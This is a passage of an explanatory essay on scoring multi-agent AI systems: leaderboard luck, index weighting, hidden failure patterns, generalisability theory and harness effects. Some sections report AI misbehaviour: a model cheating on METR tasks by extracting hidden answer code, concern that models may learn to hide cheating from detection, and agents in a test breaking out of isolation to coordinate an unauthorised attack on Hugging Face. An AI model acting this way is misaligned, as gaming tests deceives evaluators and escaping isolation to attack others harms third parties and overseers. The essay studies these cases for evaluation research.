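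Developers can also exploit the way a leaderboard works. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high by chance.

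This would be easier with agent teams, because a developer can create hundreds of versions by changing the instructions, the number of rounds or the network, without training a new model. Retesting the chosen version on new tasks would remove most of the advantage gained through luck.

### When the choice hardly matters

Many rankings survive reasonable changes, especially when the tasks correlate strongly. The ACI study's correlations make it possible to estimate how similar two differently weighted indices would be. The figures below assume standardised tasks and roughly bell-shaped scores, and the first row uses the invented loadings from the earlier worked example of an ACI score:

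| Indices compared | Correlation | Pairs of groups that change order |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and weights based on loadings | above 0.99 | about 3% |
| Equal weights and triple weight on chess | 0.96 | about 9% |
| Coding, commonsense and mathematics only, and chess and writing only | 0.68 | about 26% |

The first row suggests that people who disagree about whether a general factor exists would still rank these groups almost identically. The third row shows that the choice of tasks can matter much more than small changes in their weights.

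The kind of average also matters less when a system's results are similar across tasks. In a calculation by Smith, a computer runs one program at a speed of 1 and another at a speed of 2. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.50, 1.41 and 1.33. If the second speed is 1,000, they are 500.5, 31.6 and 2.0. An index-maker can therefore check the individual results first, and worry about which average to use only if some systems' results are very uneven.

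Agreement across the whole sample can be misleading, though, because the 108 groups in the ACI study include some very weak ones that almost any weighting would rank near the bottom. Buyers usually choose among the best few systems, whose scores are closer together, so a small change in the weights is more likely to change which one ranks first.

That is a good reason to publish a range of ranks. A leaderboard could show that a team came between second and fifth under all the weightings its makers consider reasonable, and separately show how much the rank varies when the questions change. Gordienko and colleagues tested the effect of changing the questions by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original set and recalculating accuracy, time and length. In the cases where the original ranking was consistent, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples on average,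 but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%. Only 16% of the benchmark papers reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

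## Which failures does an average conceal?

Suppose two agent systems each succeed on 80% of runs. The first fails at random, with a 20% chance of failure on each attempt at any task. The second always fails on the same fifth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. If a user can try each task three times and has a checker that recognises a correct result, the first system fails only when all three attempts fail. This happens 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time, so its success rate rises to 99.2%. The second system's success rate stays at 80% because retrying doesn't help on the tasks it always fails.

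The second system could still be the better choice, for reasons the average doesn't show. If a job requires doing the same kind of task ten times with nobody checking, the first system finishes without a mistake only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), while the second finishes 80% of such jobs. A user who knows which tasks the second system fails can also give those to someone else.

If each system attempts each task only once, even a full list of results won't show the difference, since both lists would be 80% successes. Two attempts per task would show it, because the second system would get the same result both times on every task, while the first would do so on only 68% of them (succeeding twice on 64% and failing twice on 4%).

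### Publishing results task by task

The best-known call for more detailed results is *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023). It describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but got 34.5% of darker-skinned women wrong and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised its measured accuracy without changing the program.

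Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to publish every system's result on every test item, and to label the items so that others could look for patterns. They cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. They also warned that anyone who divides results into enough small groups will find some that look bad by chance. They advised choosing the important features in advance where possible.

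Practice has only partly changed since then. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, introduced a shared format for test results and a public collection that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Results for individual items are optional, and Batzner and colleagues describe such data as still rare. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every test run already produces these records and that researchers routinely discard them after calculating the average. The paper's own archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. One objection is that developers could train their models on published test items, but the paper considers this manageable.

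Even a list of a group's right and wrong answers doesn't show how the agents reached them. *MASLab* (2025) examined the failures of AgentVerse, a method in which a language model first recruits a team of agents. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, 47% of its failures were wrong answers. In the other 53%, the system never produced an answer because an agent had used the wrong format. Accuracy counts both kinds of failure the same way, although a format error is probably much easier to fix. The researchers picked this case because its results were unusual, so the 53% isn't typical, but they saw similar problems in two other methods.

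Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, note that success rates also can't distinguish a group that combined its members' work from one that reached the right answer by coincidence. They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents. As groups grew, agents delegated and contradicted more, but the merging of separate lines of work did not keep pace. Venkatesh and Cui then made groups merge their work whenever it became too fragmented. Success rates improved most in the groups where merging had lagged furthest behind. The interaction records helped them find a repair that they would not have found from success rates alone.

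### Errors that spread and errors nobody checks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It apparently used the same 260 configurations as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. In independent teams, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In decentralised teams, agents debate. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also let agents message one another.

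| Arrangement | Average success | Error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |

The 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, based on the text the agents generated, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It can't be the ratio of the teams' failure rate to that of single agents, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put that ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. From the averages in the table, it is 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the others.

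*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a general limit on this ratio. If a group fails whenever any of its *n* agents makes an uncaught error, it can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. For example, a group of three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time would fail 27% of the time.

The word "amplification" is also misleading for independent teams, since their agents can't pass errors to one another without exchanging messages. Their mistakes go straight into the final output because nothing compares the agents' work. The 17.2 figure is therefore better evidence that checking helps than that errors spread between agents. Amplification also didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams. But they used a single amplification figure for each arrangement on all six benchmarks, which makes its effect very hard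 to separate from everything else that differs between the arrangements.

The last column of the table is more useful for diagnosis. The success rates of hybrid and centralised teams differ by only 1.1 points, which isn't statistically significant, but coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were about seven times as common in the hybrid teams. A hybrid team would therefore benefit from simpler rules for sending messages, while a centralised team would probably gain more from other changes.

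Averaging across tasks hides even more. Across all the benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the effect ranged from an 81% improvement for centralised teams on financial analysis to a 70% decline for independent teams on planning in a version of Minecraft. Financial analysis divides naturally, so one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, then spent much of its budget on messages.

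Errors spread between agents that communicate. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a small error in one agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In teams that passed work along a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time. In denser networks, an agent can receive the same error from several others, and each repetition makes the agent more likely to adopt it. If each message independently had a 30% chance of convincing an agent, five messages would have an 83% chance. The paper uses an indicator much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, and when it is above 1, one mistake can quickly reach a large part of the group.

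*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) summarises research in which agents did best in moderately sparse communication networks, which slow the spread of errors but still let useful information through. In experiments with deliberately faulty agents, teams with a hierarchy also held up better than groups of equals. According to the paper, dividing a task provides no protection against errors, because each agent does a different part and every part has to be right. If four agents each get their part right 90% of the time, the whole is right only 66% of the time.

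### Classifying breakdowns

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a widely used classification of failures in agent teams, called MAST. Experts first annotated 150 traces, which are records of what the agents did and wrote during a run, and a language model then labelled many more. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the total as 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks. MAST sorts failures into 14 kinds in three groups:

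- system design, for example when an agent's task or role is unclear
- misalignment between agents, for example when one ignores or withholds information
- verification, for example when nobody checks the result or the check is wrong

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* reports that misalignment and missing verification were the most common failures. Kim and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.88 for the classification, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so the categories seem reasonably clear.

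Cemri and colleagues also claimed that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). They argue that even capable agents can fail badly in a flawed organisation. Later evidence suggests that better models do help. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to a system that diagnoses faults and compared three models. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, also had consistently fewer failures of the kinds in MAST. This is compatible with the claim, since some failures remained, but it shows that a team's failure counts depend on its members as well as its organisation.

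*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also compared successful runs with failed ones, which matters because a common breakdown isn't necessarily harmful. Agents disobeyed the task's instructions in 11.8% of cases and accepted a wrong result after checking it in 9.1%, and verification failures strongly predicted a failed run. By contrast, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified only runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignored another agent in 30% of those runs, we couldn't tell whether this caused the failures without knowing how often it happened in successful runs.

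Some failures don't fit neatly into the MAST categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that had to estimate probabilities. In one team, later agents trusted weak evidence from earlier ones and gave a confident forecast, a clear verification failure. In another, the agents drifted towards the midpoint of their estimates, and the researchers found no single category for that.

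More recent work tries to identify which agent made the decisive mistake and when. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) observes that most of these methods rely on the trace without considering who could communicate with whom. Diagnoses are also hard to check because real failures aren't labeled with their causes. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes one solution, which is to insert known errors into runs and see whether the method finds them.

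### Right answers that the group rejects

A group's score can look good even when the group regularly discards its members' best answers. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, four different models discussed questions for four rounds and then voted. Some teams also learned which member had the most expertise on each question:

| Benchmark | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best single member | At least one member right |
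|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The team scored 86.0% on MMLU-Pro, almost the same as its best member. That score doesn't show that on at least 5.8% of the questions, the team gave a wrong answer even though some member had the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this happened at least 19.5% of the time. The researchers used only 100 questions per benchmark, so differences of a point or two mean little, but both of these rates are much larger.

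The paper concludes that failing to use expertise is a bigger problem for teams than failing to recognise it. That holds for its survival exercises, where naming the expert hardly helped. But on GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap between the team's result and the share of questions that at least one member got right. On those tasks, failing to recognise the expert seems to have been the bigger problem.

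The survival exercises show how a team can lose a good answer. In one, teams ranked equipment for survivors of a crash on the moon. The expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. A colleague acknowledged the argument, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. The more often non-experts proposed compromises, the further the team fell behind its expert. The correlation was 0.55 in this exercise and 0.69 in another, while a third showed a similar pattern that was not statistically significant. Larger teams also fell further behind their experts.

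The same habit has a benefit that these scores don't measure. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result barely changed, apparently because the agents dilute a saboteur's opinion as they do an expert's. Training agents to defer to experts might therefore raise their scores but make the team easier to manipulate, and tests without saboteurs would show only the improvement.

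### Errors that copies share

Many teams consist of copies of one model, which are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose five copies each get 80% of answers right and the group takes a majority vote. If their errors are unrelated, the group gets 94% right. If they always make the same errors, it gets 80%, just like one copy. If half of each copy's errors are shared by all five, the group gets 89% right, and adding more copies can't raise that above 90%. Testing one copy doesn't show which case applies.

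There is little direct evidence on shared errors in agent teams. Kim and colleagues found that high redundancy, a measure of how similar agents' outputs are, was associated with lower success. The correlation was only −0.14, so redundancy accounted for less than 2% of the variation in success. Redundancy is also a poor measure of shared errors because agents' outputs can be similar when they are all correct.

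Combining different models can reduce shared errors, but weaker models add errors of their own, and the group still has to select the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best of four models got 29% right, while at least one of the four was right on 47.5% of questions. The models therefore often failed on different questions, though some of the difference comes simply from having four attempts. The team got only 28%. Kim and colleagues also tested 13 teams of mixed models on a web-browsing benchmark. Centralised mixed teams did 12.6 points worse on average than teams made only of the stronger model, and decentralised ones did 2.0 points better.

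### One model with three scores

Sometimes the scoring rule hides more than the averaging does. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended on how it counted those attempts:

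| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in all three cases. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

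Cheating would be harder to score in a group of agents than in a single model like GPT-5.6 Sol. If one of ten agents got the answer by cheating and the others honestly checked and submitted it, the evaluator would have to decide whether the group had succeeded. An evaluator who read only the final message wouldn't know that an agent had cheated.

### Cooperation in an attack

A coordination score also leaves out what the agents are coordinating to do. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test with many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

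METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also assigned parts of the work to one another. The exact numbers are less certain than the overall findings, because the investigators lacked a small part of the data and relied heavily on AI agents to read the rest.

The agents in this attack had almost every quality in the four views of collective performance. They shared a goal, made complementary contributions and gained a great deal from interaction. Measures of coordination and gain would both rate them highly, and rightly, because they worked well together. A high score for collaboration is therefore no reason to trust a group, and a group more capable of useful work may also be more capable of harm.

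### Two replies

Defenders of a single score can reply that its makers could build in penalties or minimum requirements. They can also reply that a capability index was never meant to measure safety.

Penalties work for failures that are common and easy to detect, such as format errors, but they work badly for rare disasters. Suppose system X averages 90 points and launches an unauthorised attack in 1 run out of 1,000, while system Y averages 80 and never does. A penalty of 100 points per attack would lower X's average by only 0.1. For X to rank below Y, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 points. X's score would then depend mostly on luck, because in a test of 1,000 runs it would have a 37% chance of never attacking, keeping its 90 points and ranking first.

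A minimum requirement avoids the need to choose a penalty, because good results on one kind of task cannot make up for falling below the minimum on another. A rule requiring at least 50% success on every kind of task would catch the system in the opening example that always fails on the same fifth of tasks, provided that those tasks form a recognisable group. Rare failures require many tests. Evaluators would need about 3,000 runs without an attack to be 95% confident that attacks occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, and runs with hundreds of agents are expensive.

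Both methods also depend on detecting the cheating. METR's standard rule in effect penalises cheating, since it counts a successful cheat as a failure. If a model learned to hide its cheating, its time horizon would rise from 11 hours towards 270 even if its abilities stayed the same. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

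Penalties for breaking rules can mislead a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a system is. A group that breaks the rules skilfully would get a low score, though the regulator needs to know about that skill. A buyer has more reason to want the penalty, because a team that cheats is of little use for honest work.

The second reply, that capability and safety are different things, is sound. METR concentrated on capability when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It considers capability the more important limit on the risk of catastrophic loss of control for current models, and expects alignment (whether a model's aims match what people want) to matter more as capabilities improve. An index of agent teams could also concentrate on capability if its makers named it accordingly. They would also have to keep people from using it as a general measure of quality, which is harder. Zhou and colleagues have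 already built predicted ACI into a method for designing teams, and a designer who maximises such a score may strengthen a team's ability to coordinate without examining what else the team might coordinate on.

This reply also applies only to what a group uses its abilities for. Overruled experts, shared errors and tasks that always fail are limits on capability, so an index meant to measure only capability should still reveal them.

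A developer could publish the capability score with a separate count of serious incidents and the number of runs. The number of runs matters because a record of no incidents in 100 runs is still compatible with an incident rate of almost 3%.

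## Does a score belong to the system or to the test conditions?

A score describes a system only if it stays roughly the same when irrelevant conditions change. If a team of agents scores 80 with one set of instructions and 50 with a reworded version, each score depends on the wording as well as the team.

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, offers a way to check this. It splits the variation in scores into parts and asks how much comes from the thing people want to measure. For agent systems, the parts would be:

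- the system
- the task
- the protocol, meaning the software, instructions, budget and scoring rules of the test
- the run, since a system can do better or worse on a second attempt

### A worked example

Suppose researchers test many systems on many tasks, under several protocols and with repeated runs. These variances are invented:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| System | 40 | Some systems do better overall |
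| Task | 200 | Some tasks are harder for every system |
| Protocol | 20 | Some protocols raise every system's score |
| System × task | 60 | Some systems suit particular tasks |
| System × protocol | 30 | Some systems suit particular protocols |
| Run | 50 | Luck |

The system's part is 40 out of 400, or 10% of the variation in single results. But half of the variation comes from tasks that are harder for everyone, which doesn't affect the ranking if all systems do the same tasks. The same is true of a protocol that helps every system equally. Only the last three rows can put systems in the wrong order, and averaging makes them smaller:

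*generalisability = S / (S + ST/t + SP/p + R/(t × p × r))*

S, ST, SP and R are the variances for system, system × task, system × protocol and run, and *t*, *p* and *r* are the numbers of tasks, protocols and runs. The result is between 0 and 1, and higher values mean a more dependable ranking:

| Tasks | Protocols | Runs | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 0.54 |
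| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.81 |

Using ten times as many tasks barely helps, because most of the error comes from trying only one protocol.

A buyer who will use each system exactly as the researchers tested it doesn't have this problem, because the protocol is part of the product and the protocol's 20 and 30 count as real differences between systems. With 20 tasks and one run, generalisability rises to 0.94 on the same data. A regulator checking whether a system exceeds a fixed limit has a harder problem than someone ranking systems, because difficult tasks and generous protocols shift the score itself. With 20 tasks and one protocol, the regulator's figure is only 0.38.

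### What published data show

No published study seems to have split the scores of interacting groups in this way. The closest is *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. It rated models, and also combinations of a model and a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives a model its tools and memory and turns its output into actions.

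Rankings of model–scaffold pairs had a generalisability of between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark, compared with between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the figures for models by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected figure from 0.44 to 0.75.

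Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates of how much the scaffold matters are uncertain. Repeated attempts were also too rare for Hardy and colleagues to separate luck from other leftover variation. This problem is common. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a test with only one run per system can't measure its own noise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, randomness in how a model generates text, tool errors, and time limits as sources of noise.

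### One model on two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
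| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the only memory it adds is the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two headline figures come from different effort levels. Switching harnesses changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Changing the effort level changed the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but only about three on the Provider Adapter harness, so whether extra reasoning helps also depends on the harness.

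OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

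The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to have one, but a standard setup can still disadvantage a model trained to rely on memory that the setup discards. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled scores for both the standard setup and provider-specific settings, so readers can see how models compare under the same conditions and how well a model does with the features built for it.

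Without the labels, readers can easily confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The gap on the Standard harness was 55 points, but this comparison made it look like 92.

In a team of agents, the harness also carries messages and shared notes, so it is even harder to treat as a neutral background. A practical rule is to count whatever the user receives as part of the system and anything used only for testing as a test condition. For example, a hint in the HiddenBench experiments told agents that the facts were divided among them. That hint would be part of the system if the developer included it in the agents' permanent instructions, but a test condition if only the researchers could supply it.

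### Six designs under one protocol

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in protocol. Their framework, BenchAgent, gives a single agent and six multi-agent designs the same model (GPT-4.1), tools, answer format and scoring. On ten benchmarks covering reasoning, coding and tool use, the single agent averaged 74.1%. Only EvoAgent did better, at 75.6%, a lead that Fu and colleagues treat as within the uncertainty of a single run. The other five designs trailed the single agent by 2.56 to 11.29 points.

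The systems were tested under the same protocol but used different amounts of computation. ChatEval used about 106,000 tokens per question and the single agent used 27,000, while three of the five designs that did worse used under 14,000. The results therefore don't show how those three would have done with as much computation as the single agent.

A later version of the paper reports three runs and the number of right answers in each, which is enough for a rough split of the variance:

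| Source | Variance (squared percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System | 15 |
| System × benchmark | 73 |
| Run | 2 |

Random variation between runs hardly matters here, but which design is best depends heavily on the benchmark. The generalisability of the ten-benchmark average is about 0.66, whether it uses one run or three. With 30 similar benchmarks it would be about 0.85. These estimates are loose because they come from only seven systems. They also come from a single protocol, so they can't show how much the protocol matters.

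EvoAgent's small lead shows the same pattern. It was ahead of the single agent in all three runs, by 1.4, 0.8 and 1.3 points, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain it. But the lead depends on one set of reasoning tasks, BBH, where EvoAgent averaged 94.6% and the single agent 78.3%. Without BBH, the single agent would be half a point ahead.

The choice of model can also reverse the result. On GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and reading files, a design called Jarvis got 46.7% right with GPT-4.1, compared with 37.6% for the single agent. With Qwen3-32B, the single agent did better, getting 30.9% right compared with 26.1% for Jarvis. These were single runs on 165 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

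Fu and colleagues also ran a workflow in the style of Anthropic's Claude Code, which creates new agents as it goes. It scored 66.7% on GAIA with GPT-4.1. They could not rebuild it inside BenchAgent without changing how it works, so it ran on its own software with its own limits. Any common protocol makes comparisons cleaner by excluding or altering designs that don't fit it.

### Why accuracy peaked at 16 agents

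*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026, Harvard and NTT Research) shows how much a result can depend on group size and communication. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag and has to name the country. In the pairwise version, one agent at a time sends its guess to another. In the broadcast version, every agent sees all the others' guesses. GPT-4o agents in the pairwise version were most accurate in groups of 16.

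Small groups may not have enough evidence, while large groups have more of both the revealing and the misleading kind. Suppose each piece of flag has a 25% chance of revealing the right country and a 5% chance of pointing to a similar flag. A group of 4 has a 32% chance of holding no revealing piece, compared with 1% for a group of 16. But the chance that someone holds a misleading piece rises from 19% with 4 agents to 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. Agents with seemingly clear evidence tend to stick to their answer, so large groups often split into two camps. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, these effects aren't quite enough to produce the peak. Undecided agents must also lean towards the wrong country.

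The score also depends on the scoring rule. A group's score was the share of its agents that ended with the right answer, so a group split 60–40 in favour of that answer got 0.60. Under a majority vote, the same group would have got full marks. Part of the decline in large groups could therefore disappear under a different rule.

Other conditions also had large effects. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents beat groups of eight GPT-5.4 agents in the pairwise version and lost to them in the broadcast version. In broadcast groups, instructions about how to use other agents' guesses raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.81. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions from this game about deployed groups of agents, so 16 is not a recommended team size.

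Conditions don't always matter this much. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 searched a landscape for the highest payoff. The communication network made little difference, but one variant of the language-model agent got close to the peak in 62–76% of cases and the other in 25–54%. Only tests that vary the conditions can show which of them matter for a given system.

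### Two million agents and few replies

So far, it has at least been clear which agents were in the group. MoltBook, the platform where AI agents post and comment, has over two million members, and none of them has to answer anyone. *Superminds Test* treated the whole platform as one group. In April 2026, the researchers reported what happened when their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, posted three kinds of task:

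| Tier | Task | Posts | Posts with replies | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 35 | 4 posts drew a correct answer |
| Information synthesis | School arithmetic with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Basic interaction | Continue a count, such as 2, 4, 6 | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 replies correct |

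On the first tier, the platform answered 0.19% of questions correctly, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.2 alone and 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers judged each discussion as a whole, the platform scored 0.14%. They conclude that collective intelligence doesn't emerge from scale alone.

The 0.19% combines two rates. Only 1.6% of the posts got a reply, and 11.4% of those (four of 35) got a correct one. On the same 35 questions, GPT-5.2 got five right (14.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven (20.0%). In another of the researchers' tests, GPT-5.2 got only three of the 35 right, so this comparison is too noisy to show that the replies were worse than a single model's answers.

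The low score could be due to the agents, the platform or the habit of not answering. Poor reasoning is an unlikely explanation, at least for the arithmetic, because the agents that attempted it nearly always succeeded. But ten of the 17 replies to the counting posts were off-topic or spam, and about three quarters of the comments on the exam questions were superficial or irrelevant.

The score was low mostly because agents didn't answer. Ordinary discussions on MoltBook also rarely go beyond one round of replies, even under popular posts, so the silence wasn't just a reaction to the test posts. Agents may have read a post and moved on, or the platform may never have shown it to them, and a count of comments doesn't show which. Researchers could put the same agents on another platform, or tell them to answer every question they see. If the score rose sharply in either case, it would be wrong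 to blame the original low score on the agents' ability.

Two million is also a misleading group size. The 35 exam posts with replies drew 111 comments, about three per post, so the test mostly measured tiny groups that formed by chance.

Where to draw the system's boundary depends on the purpose of the score. For someone deciding whether to post a hard problem on MoltBook, silence is a failure and 0.19% is the relevant figure. That figure is nearly useless to someone who wants to know what these agents could do if they had to cooperate. The boundary can also move during a task, as it did when more agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face while it was under way.

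### Rating teams whose members change

Human teams and firms often change members, and people still rate them usefully. Tanaka himself compares AI agents to employees in destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, saying that adding agents doesn't automatically improve performance, just as hiring more people doesn't automatically make a company more effective.

A football league table is a useful ranking of clubs, even though they buy and sell players, because every club fields eleven players under the same rules and plays dozens of matches. Clubs also usually replace only some of their players at a time, so training methods and tactics can survive. If a club replaced its whole squad overnight, its old position in the table would be a poor guide to its next match.

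Agent systems can change just that quickly. A developer can replace the model behind every agent in an afternoon, and the new model may suit the old organisation badly, as the GAIA results with Jarvis suggest. A score for an agent system therefore needs three conditions that a football league largely provides:

- The configuration has to stay fixed during the test, and a major change requires a new score. In an open group, the rules for joining can stay fixed while researchers draw new members for each run. If the score hardly changes from one draw to the next, it describes the rules and the kind of agent they admit, and the particular members matter little.
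- The budget has to be stated, since a team that can use ten times as many tokens is a different competitor.
- Testing has to be repeated, with different tasks and protocols as well as new runs.

MoltBook as a whole meets none of these conditions, but a team of five agents with a fixed model and a token limit could meet all of them.

### What to report beside a score

Anyone who publishes a scalar score for an agent system should also report:

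- the model versions and reasoning settings, the number of agents, their instructions, who can communicate with whom, and how the group arrives at its final answer
- who can join or leave, and whether anyone did during the test
- the harness, including what the agents can remember and which tools they have
- the budget limit and the tokens, time and money that the system actually used
- the tasks, the version of the test and the date
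- the scoring rule, including how it treats silence, answers in the wrong format and cheating
- the result of a single agent or independent agents on the same budget
- the number of runs, and how much the score varied between runs, tasks and protocols

Current practice covers part of this list. *MAC-Bench* (2026) compares a single agent with four multi-agent systems on 48 business and software tasks. On each task, every system gets the same limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens. The limit covers input as well as output, so the messages agents read from one another count towards it. But each system attempted each task only once with each model, so nobody can tell from the results how much luck contributed.

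Full testing under many protocols would be expensive. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), a paper on language models used to label and judge text, recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in real use. For an agent team, that might mean trying three sets of instructions and two harnesses on 20 tasks, then spending the rest of the budget on the largest source of variation.
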